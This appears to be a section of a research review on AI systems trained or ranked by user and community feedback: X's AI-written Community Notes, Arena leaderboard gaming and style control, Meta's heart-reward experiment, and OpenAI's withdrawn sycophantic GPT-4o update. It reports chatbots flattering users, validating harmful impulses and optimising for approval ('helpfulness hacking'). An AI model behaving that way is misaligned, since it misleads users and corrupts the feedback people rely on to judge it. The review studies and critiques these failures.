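The Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built at X, is the strongest candidate for community feedback training in actual use. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of X's Grok model with extra training to research and write notes. The paper describes this training only as drawing on "what people previously found helpful". It does not disclose the reward or the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method resembles the one that Li and colleagues proposed.

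Training the writer is only one of several places where the system uses the community's past judgements.

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note from anyone, and drops most of the others.
2. CN Grok and an ordinary Grok model, which has only instructions, each write up to three drafts.
3. A small model trained on past ratings and tags picks the best draft from each writer.
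4. A customised Grok model predicts whether the draft would reach helpful status, and rejects weak ones. Other filters compare the draft with recent successes and failures and inspect its sources.
5. After publication, another model watches the ratings arrive and may delete the note after as few as three.

In June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts, of which about 117,000 passed the first filtering step. The system drafted notes for about 77,000 of those and published notes on 8,981. Notes on 946 posts earned helpful status.

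Over four weeks that month, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while using 22% of the ratings. It earned nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. This saves volunteers' time, but it doesn't measure how well CN Grok writes. A system with an untrained writer could also get more helpful notes per rating by choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed and deleting failing notes before they use up more ratings.

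Miller and colleagues report results for the whole system but don't show how it performs with the ordinary model in place of CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, the system could publish both models' notes if both passed the filters, so they could have compared the ratings on those posts to see whether training improved the notes that survive filtering. Outside groups are less able to answer this question, because X forbids using its content to train a foundation or frontier model.

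Even AI writers that aren't trained on the ratings have to adapt to the raters, because X uses a score based on ratings to limit how many notes they may publish. The score is the number of a writer's notes rated helpful minus the number rated "not helpful", divided by all its notes that count. A writer scoring 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% may publish 500. If a writer has 100 notes that count, with 12 rated helpful and 2 not helpful, getting ten more of those notes rated helpful would raise its limit tenfold. Developers therefore have a strong reason to optimise for the score by hand, rewriting their instructions until raters approve.

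### Revising drafts instead of the model

Since February 2026, X has also used feedback to improve individual notes. Grok drafts a "collaborative note", volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may write a new version. The feedback does not change the model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 19,146 versions of such notes on 10,600 posts.

Two in five suggestions disputed a claim, and about one in five were about whether the post needed a note. Grok was most likely to adopt criticism of sources (37.7%) and editorial advice (31.3%), and almost never adopted value judgements (1.2%). Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing a reader could check, such as a link or a claim that evidence could refute.

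Final versions scored higher than first drafts. The paper attributes this to the feedback, but part of the rise probably comes from which notes were revised. Grok is more likely to replace a note after raters have marked it unhelpful, so revised notes often start with unusually low scores, and some would have recovered with any new version and a new set of raters. The study did not include a comparison group of notes that Grok rewrote without suggestions. Adopting a suggestion that disputed a claim was associated with a gain of 0.085 in the bridging score, but whether a suggestion was verifiable made no clear difference. Raters may be responding more to how a corrected note reads than to the evidence behind the correction, although with only 285 revisions the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of verifiability.

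Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. This rate is a poor measure of quality because the median collaborative note had five raters, half of what helpful status effectively requires, and only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. For 76.5% of the posts, nobody had proposed any other kind of note, so many of these posts may have drawn little interest.

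### Uniformity, writers and raters

The evidence on blandness is indirect. Every AI-written note in the R Street Institute's data contained a link, compared with 88% of human notes, and AI writers relied more on news agencies and fact-checking sites. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study were less toxic than the human ones. These differences are consistent with the worry about a single inoffensive style, but they are averages, and none of these studies measured how much the notes resemble one another or whether they became more alike as developers tuned the writers. The Community Writer's filter, which compares drafts with recent results, could plausibly make its notes more alike, though it is instructed to reject only specific repeated mistakes.

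A small number of accounts now write a much larger share of visible notes. Soon after AI writers arrived in September 2025, eight accounts were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day, according to a count by the Tow Center in the Columbia Journalism Review. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator. If those accounts use similar models, they could repeat the same mistake under many posts.

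Human volunteers have kept writing notes so far. Indicator found that 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote at least one note per month in 2024, and that the number fell for most of 2025. AI writers can't have caused much of that decline, because they wrote only 0.2% of notes in September 2025. From then until March 2026, volunteers wrote 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, according to the R Street Institute. That period ended before AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, so it is little evidence of how volunteers respond to being outnumbered.

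AI writers have widened coverage. In Miller and colleagues' data for June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, while 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues interpret the lack of human notes as a sign that volunteers were content with the AI version. But volunteers might not have written about those posts even without the AI notes, in which case the posts would otherwise have had no note.

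The strain on raters is easier to measure. In the R Street Institute's data, raters marked AI-written notes as not needed 277,282 times. If each rating took a minute and a half, that is about 6,900 hours of volunteer work. Quotas and early deletion limit this waste, as the Community Writer's small share of ratings suggests.

### Helpful status and truth

To be rated helpful, a note must have enough readers, address a post that people think deserves correction, and use wording and sources that satisfy raters on both sides. Accuracy matters only so far as raters notice it, and a true note can fail on any of the other conditions. The R Street Institute found that the AI notes that raters rejected were often correct. One accurately explained the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

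Research on notes written by people suggests that notes rated helpful are usually accurate, but that many accurate notes never earn that rating. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Stewart and colleagues describe a report on election misinformation, a more divisive subject, in which 74% of the accurate notes never won enough agreement to appear.

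The 97% figure doesn't show how much the raters contributed. If 97% of the rejected notes were also accurate, helpful status would not indicate accuracy, and the high rate would be due to the writers. If only 70% of the rejected notes were accurate, the raters would be helping to select accurate notes. A volunteer who takes the trouble to find a good source probably also gets the facts right, so approval can correlate with accuracy in human-written notes even if raters check nothing. That correlation may not hold for notes written by a model trained on approval.

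For model-written notes, the closest field evidence on accuracy comes from Li and Bakker. Among less favourable ratings, raters ticked "incorrect" for 24.0% of the model's notes and 22.6% of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The sites the model cited had a higher average reliability rating, 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for human notes, but about 40% of the model's links and 58% of the human ones went to sites without a rating. Neither measure tests truth directly, because raters tag only the errors they notice and a note can cite a reliable newspaper for something it never reported.

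Offline tests often use the community's verdict to set the standard for a good note. In tests of *GitSearch*, a note-writing system by Singh, Jaidka and Kan (2026), a language model scores each note from 1 to 5 on how well its facts agree with a human note that raters found helpful. If the human note is wrong, a model scores higher for repeating the error than for correcting it. Miller and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which experts assessed model-written corrections, but the system that wrote them never ran on X, so the corrections had no helpful status to compare with the experts' verdicts.

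X has some checks that don't rely on predicted approval. For posts with pictures or video, the Community Writer compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, and rejects a note if, for example, it claims that a picture is old but the source doesn't contain that picture. A language model also estimates the accuracy of each collaborative note, and the note must pass this check. These checks should catch some false notes, but Miller and colleagues do not report how many get through.

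None of these studies compares the helpful status of model-written notes with an independent judgement of their truth, so helpfulness hacking on X has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. Fact-checkers could test for it directly and fairly cheaply by judging random samples of helpful-rated notes by CN Grok and by the ordinary Grok model, without knowing which model wrote them. If 97% of one group and 94% of the other were accurate, about 750 notes from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the R Street Institute's middle estimate of an hour per note and $55 an hour, the audit would cost about $83,000.

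## Field evidence from chat assistants ranked and trained by their users

Unlike Community Notes raters, who judge text meant for every reader of a post, chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Their votes on public leaderboards can influence which version of a model a company releases, and companies can use their reactions inside a chat app directly in the training reward. Companies and their critics have published a fair amount about both uses, including two cases in which training on reactions changed a chatbot in ways its developer didn't want.

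### Separating style from the rest of a vote

Visitors to Arena, which was called LMArena for a time, vote without knowing which models wrote the two answers. Arena ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one strength per model instead of one reward per answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, adds style to the formula:

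P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one respect: length, lists, headers or bold text. The program estimates the weights g together with the strengths. For length, z starts as the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales each z to make the weights comparable.

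| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, and one with the same advantage in lists wins 51%. Lists have a larger weight when the formula leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

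Suppose a model wins 55% of votes against a rival, and its answers are always longer by one standard deviation. Winning 55% corresponds to a gap of 0.20 in the formula. Length adds 0.249 to the gap, so without it the gap would be about −0.05. Under the formula, the model would win only 49% of votes if the answers were equally long.

The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking.

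| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for layout | Adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model, and its high rank had surprised people. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, examined published examples of the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The style adjustment accounts for the lists but not the refusals, which are arguably part of an answer's substance.

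LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Answers that explain their reasoning are longer and may also be correct more often, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the effect of length. The adjustment also covers only the features that someone chose to measure. In 2025, after recent models had begun to sound more emotional, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the sentiment of the answer, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena planned to extend this version to every category of the leaderboard.

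A developer could use the same method in training by fitting a reward model with style terms and dropping those terms when scoring the policy's answers. Training would then no longer reward length itself. It probably wouldn't prevent over-optimisation, because correcting for length didn't do so in the earlier DPO experiments.

### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. An experimental version of one, Maverick, ranked second on Arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different version of Maverick for download.

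Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In Meta's defence, the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and the model's name on Arena included "Experimental" (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

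When Arena made its statement, it had not yet published results for the downloadable version. The experimental version's second place was therefore poor evidence of how voters would rate the downloadable one, and heise online noted that it was unclear how much difference the tuning made. We also can't tell from the rank whether the experimental version was less accurate, or whether Meta trained it on votes or reached the same style in another way.

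### Private testing and the operators' reply

A company can also raise its score without any tuning, by submitting several versions and publishing the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

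The best of several such scores is likely to be due partly to luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote, so a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

Arena replied that the two scores have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is not unusual. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its best score is exploiting this kind of luck. The margins were about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

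Arena's strongest point is that the advantage fades, because visitors keep voting after the release and their new votes correct a lucky score. Arena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero with more votes. It also objects to a simulation in which private testing added far more, because the size of the effect depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This criticism seems fair, since the paper gives two different results for the simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

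Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first response, on social media, skipped the question of companies picking their best result. Arena's longer reply does address it. For any company that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

Fresh votes correct for luck, but any real difference in appeal between the versions remains. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether this is right depends on how well votes track the target. A company that picks one version out of 27 by its votes is optimising for votes, even if it never trains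 on them, and the gain may be mostly in style.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many versions privately. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. They also disagree about the share of votes that go to open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena disputes a figure of 8.8% and puts the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training isn't fully open, for a total of 38.6%.

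### Training on Arena data

Companies that serve their own models on Arena receive every prompt sent to those models. These prompts are valuable because visitors repeat them. In Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times on the same amount of data, changing only the share that came from Arena contests. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. For Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

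| Share of Arena data | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains on Arena don't carry over to other tasks. Their evidence is fairly weak, because few people would expect training on chat data to improve scores on a multiple-choice test. Tests of open-ended writing, coding or factual accuracy would have been more informative.

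Arena objects that the experiment involved no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model tuned on this kind of data. Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy, for example, did better on Arena-Hard while getting worse on other tests. The experiment also trained the model on examples instead of using votes as a reward. It's good evidence that a model can adapt to Arena's prompts and to a judge's taste, but only indirect evidence of what human voters would have preferred.

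### Hearts as part of the reward

Meta's experiment with heart reactions used human feedback as a reward, and the researchers could test the result on real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight the hearts received. All three also used a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both based on expert annotators' judgements.

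They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like a chatbot will both react to it and come back.

The reward model predicted hearts well, with an AUROC of 0.85 on new conversations. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. Han and colleagues therefore expected the reward model to help only with tone and style.

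In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

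Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. The estimate for the smaller weight is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, but the differences in reward are easier to interpret. A drop of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. In their summary, Han and colleagues claim a 28% increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but that description fits the smaller weight much better.

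In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. With either weight, it asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. If that ratio for "bye" messages still held after training, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 points of the 28% rise. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since the length of the answers hardly changed.

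The live test measured hearts, which the reward model also predicts, so it confirms that training on predicted hearts produces real ones. It doesn't show that users got better answers, and Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the new versions stayed longer. Goodbyes could shorten conversations that people wanted to continue.

Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. An unnecessary goodbye would then earn no heart reward, as long as it scored low on helpfulness. They did not try this, and instead limited the damage by giving the heart reward a smaller weight.

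### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback in the same month as the Llama 4 release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

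OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several possible causes of the updated model's sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI had seen stored information about a user make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it in general. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

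Meta's experiment makes this last explanation plausible. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed the same, but adding hearts at 0.3 cut their combined share of the total to 77%, and the helpfulness score fell. A new reward can do harm even if it doesn't favour bad answers, because it reduces the relative weight of the existing rewards.

OpenAI does not say how heavily it weighted the thumbs reward, or compare the updated model with an otherwise identical one trained without that reward. Its explanation is an early judgement by people who know the system, and outsiders can't check how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was blunter and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

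Before release, the update generally did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI also had no test for flattery among those it used to decide on releases. It weighed the experts' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

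The live test had the same weakness as Meta's. It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so a more flattering model will do well on it if users enjoy flattery. Only the expert testers applied a different standard.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to make hands-on testing count more, to let some users volunteer for an earlier test phase, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in the feedback it collects. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings, which seems reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

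### What people think of answers that take their side

Ratings would do little to encourage flattery if users couldn't recognise it at all, or disliked it when they did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people respond to flattery when the subject is a personal conflict. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined that they were the person asking for advice, and saw an answer that either supported or criticised that person. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

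The table compares people who received the supportive answers with those who received the critical ones.

| Measure | Described conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

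People therefore gave better ratings to the answers that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to three experiments with 2,405 people and reported similar conclusions in *Science*.

The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In the live experiment, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few real assistants would do. Some of the difference may come from people reacting against harsh criticism. A balanced assistant might have lost fewer points on quality, but the comparison did not include a neutral chatbot. The experiments also measured what people said they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

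Style control would probably not remove this kind of flattery from the votes. In the reading experiment, the researchers also varied whether the answer sounded like a close friend or a machine. How right people felt depended on whose side the answer took, not on how it sounded. Participants also described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so a developer would learn little about flattery by asking users whether the answers were unbiased.

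On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was at fault. In the same research, Cheng and colleagues asked 11 language models to judge 2,000 posts where the community had decided against the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the models are too lenient, because every post in the set had a verdict against the poster and a model that answered at random would clear half of them. Testing the models on posts where the community sided with the poster would show whether they are lenient or just bad at predicting verdicts. The paper's comparison on general advice is better evidence of leniency. In the *Science* version, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

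The study included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the thumbs reward in that update can't be the only source of this tendency. Cheng and colleagues think training on immediate user satisfaction has probably contributed, but they did not train any models to test this.

The four conflicts in the reading experiment came from Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. For the critical answer, the researchers had GPT-4o restate, in its own style, the argument of the comment that Reddit's members had voted to the top. People who imagined themselves as the poster nevertheless gave higher ratings to the answer that contradicted this argument.

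The bystanders may be wrong, since they have heard only one side and some may enjoy condemning a stranger. They were also voting on who was at fault, not on whether an answer would help the poster. But they have no reason to want the poster cleared, so their votes contain information that the poster's own rating lacks. Thumbs and hearts come from the person who received the answer, and so do most votes on Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. For advice about conflicts, a developer could ask people with no stake in the matter to rate a sample of the same answers, then look for cases where they disagree with the users.
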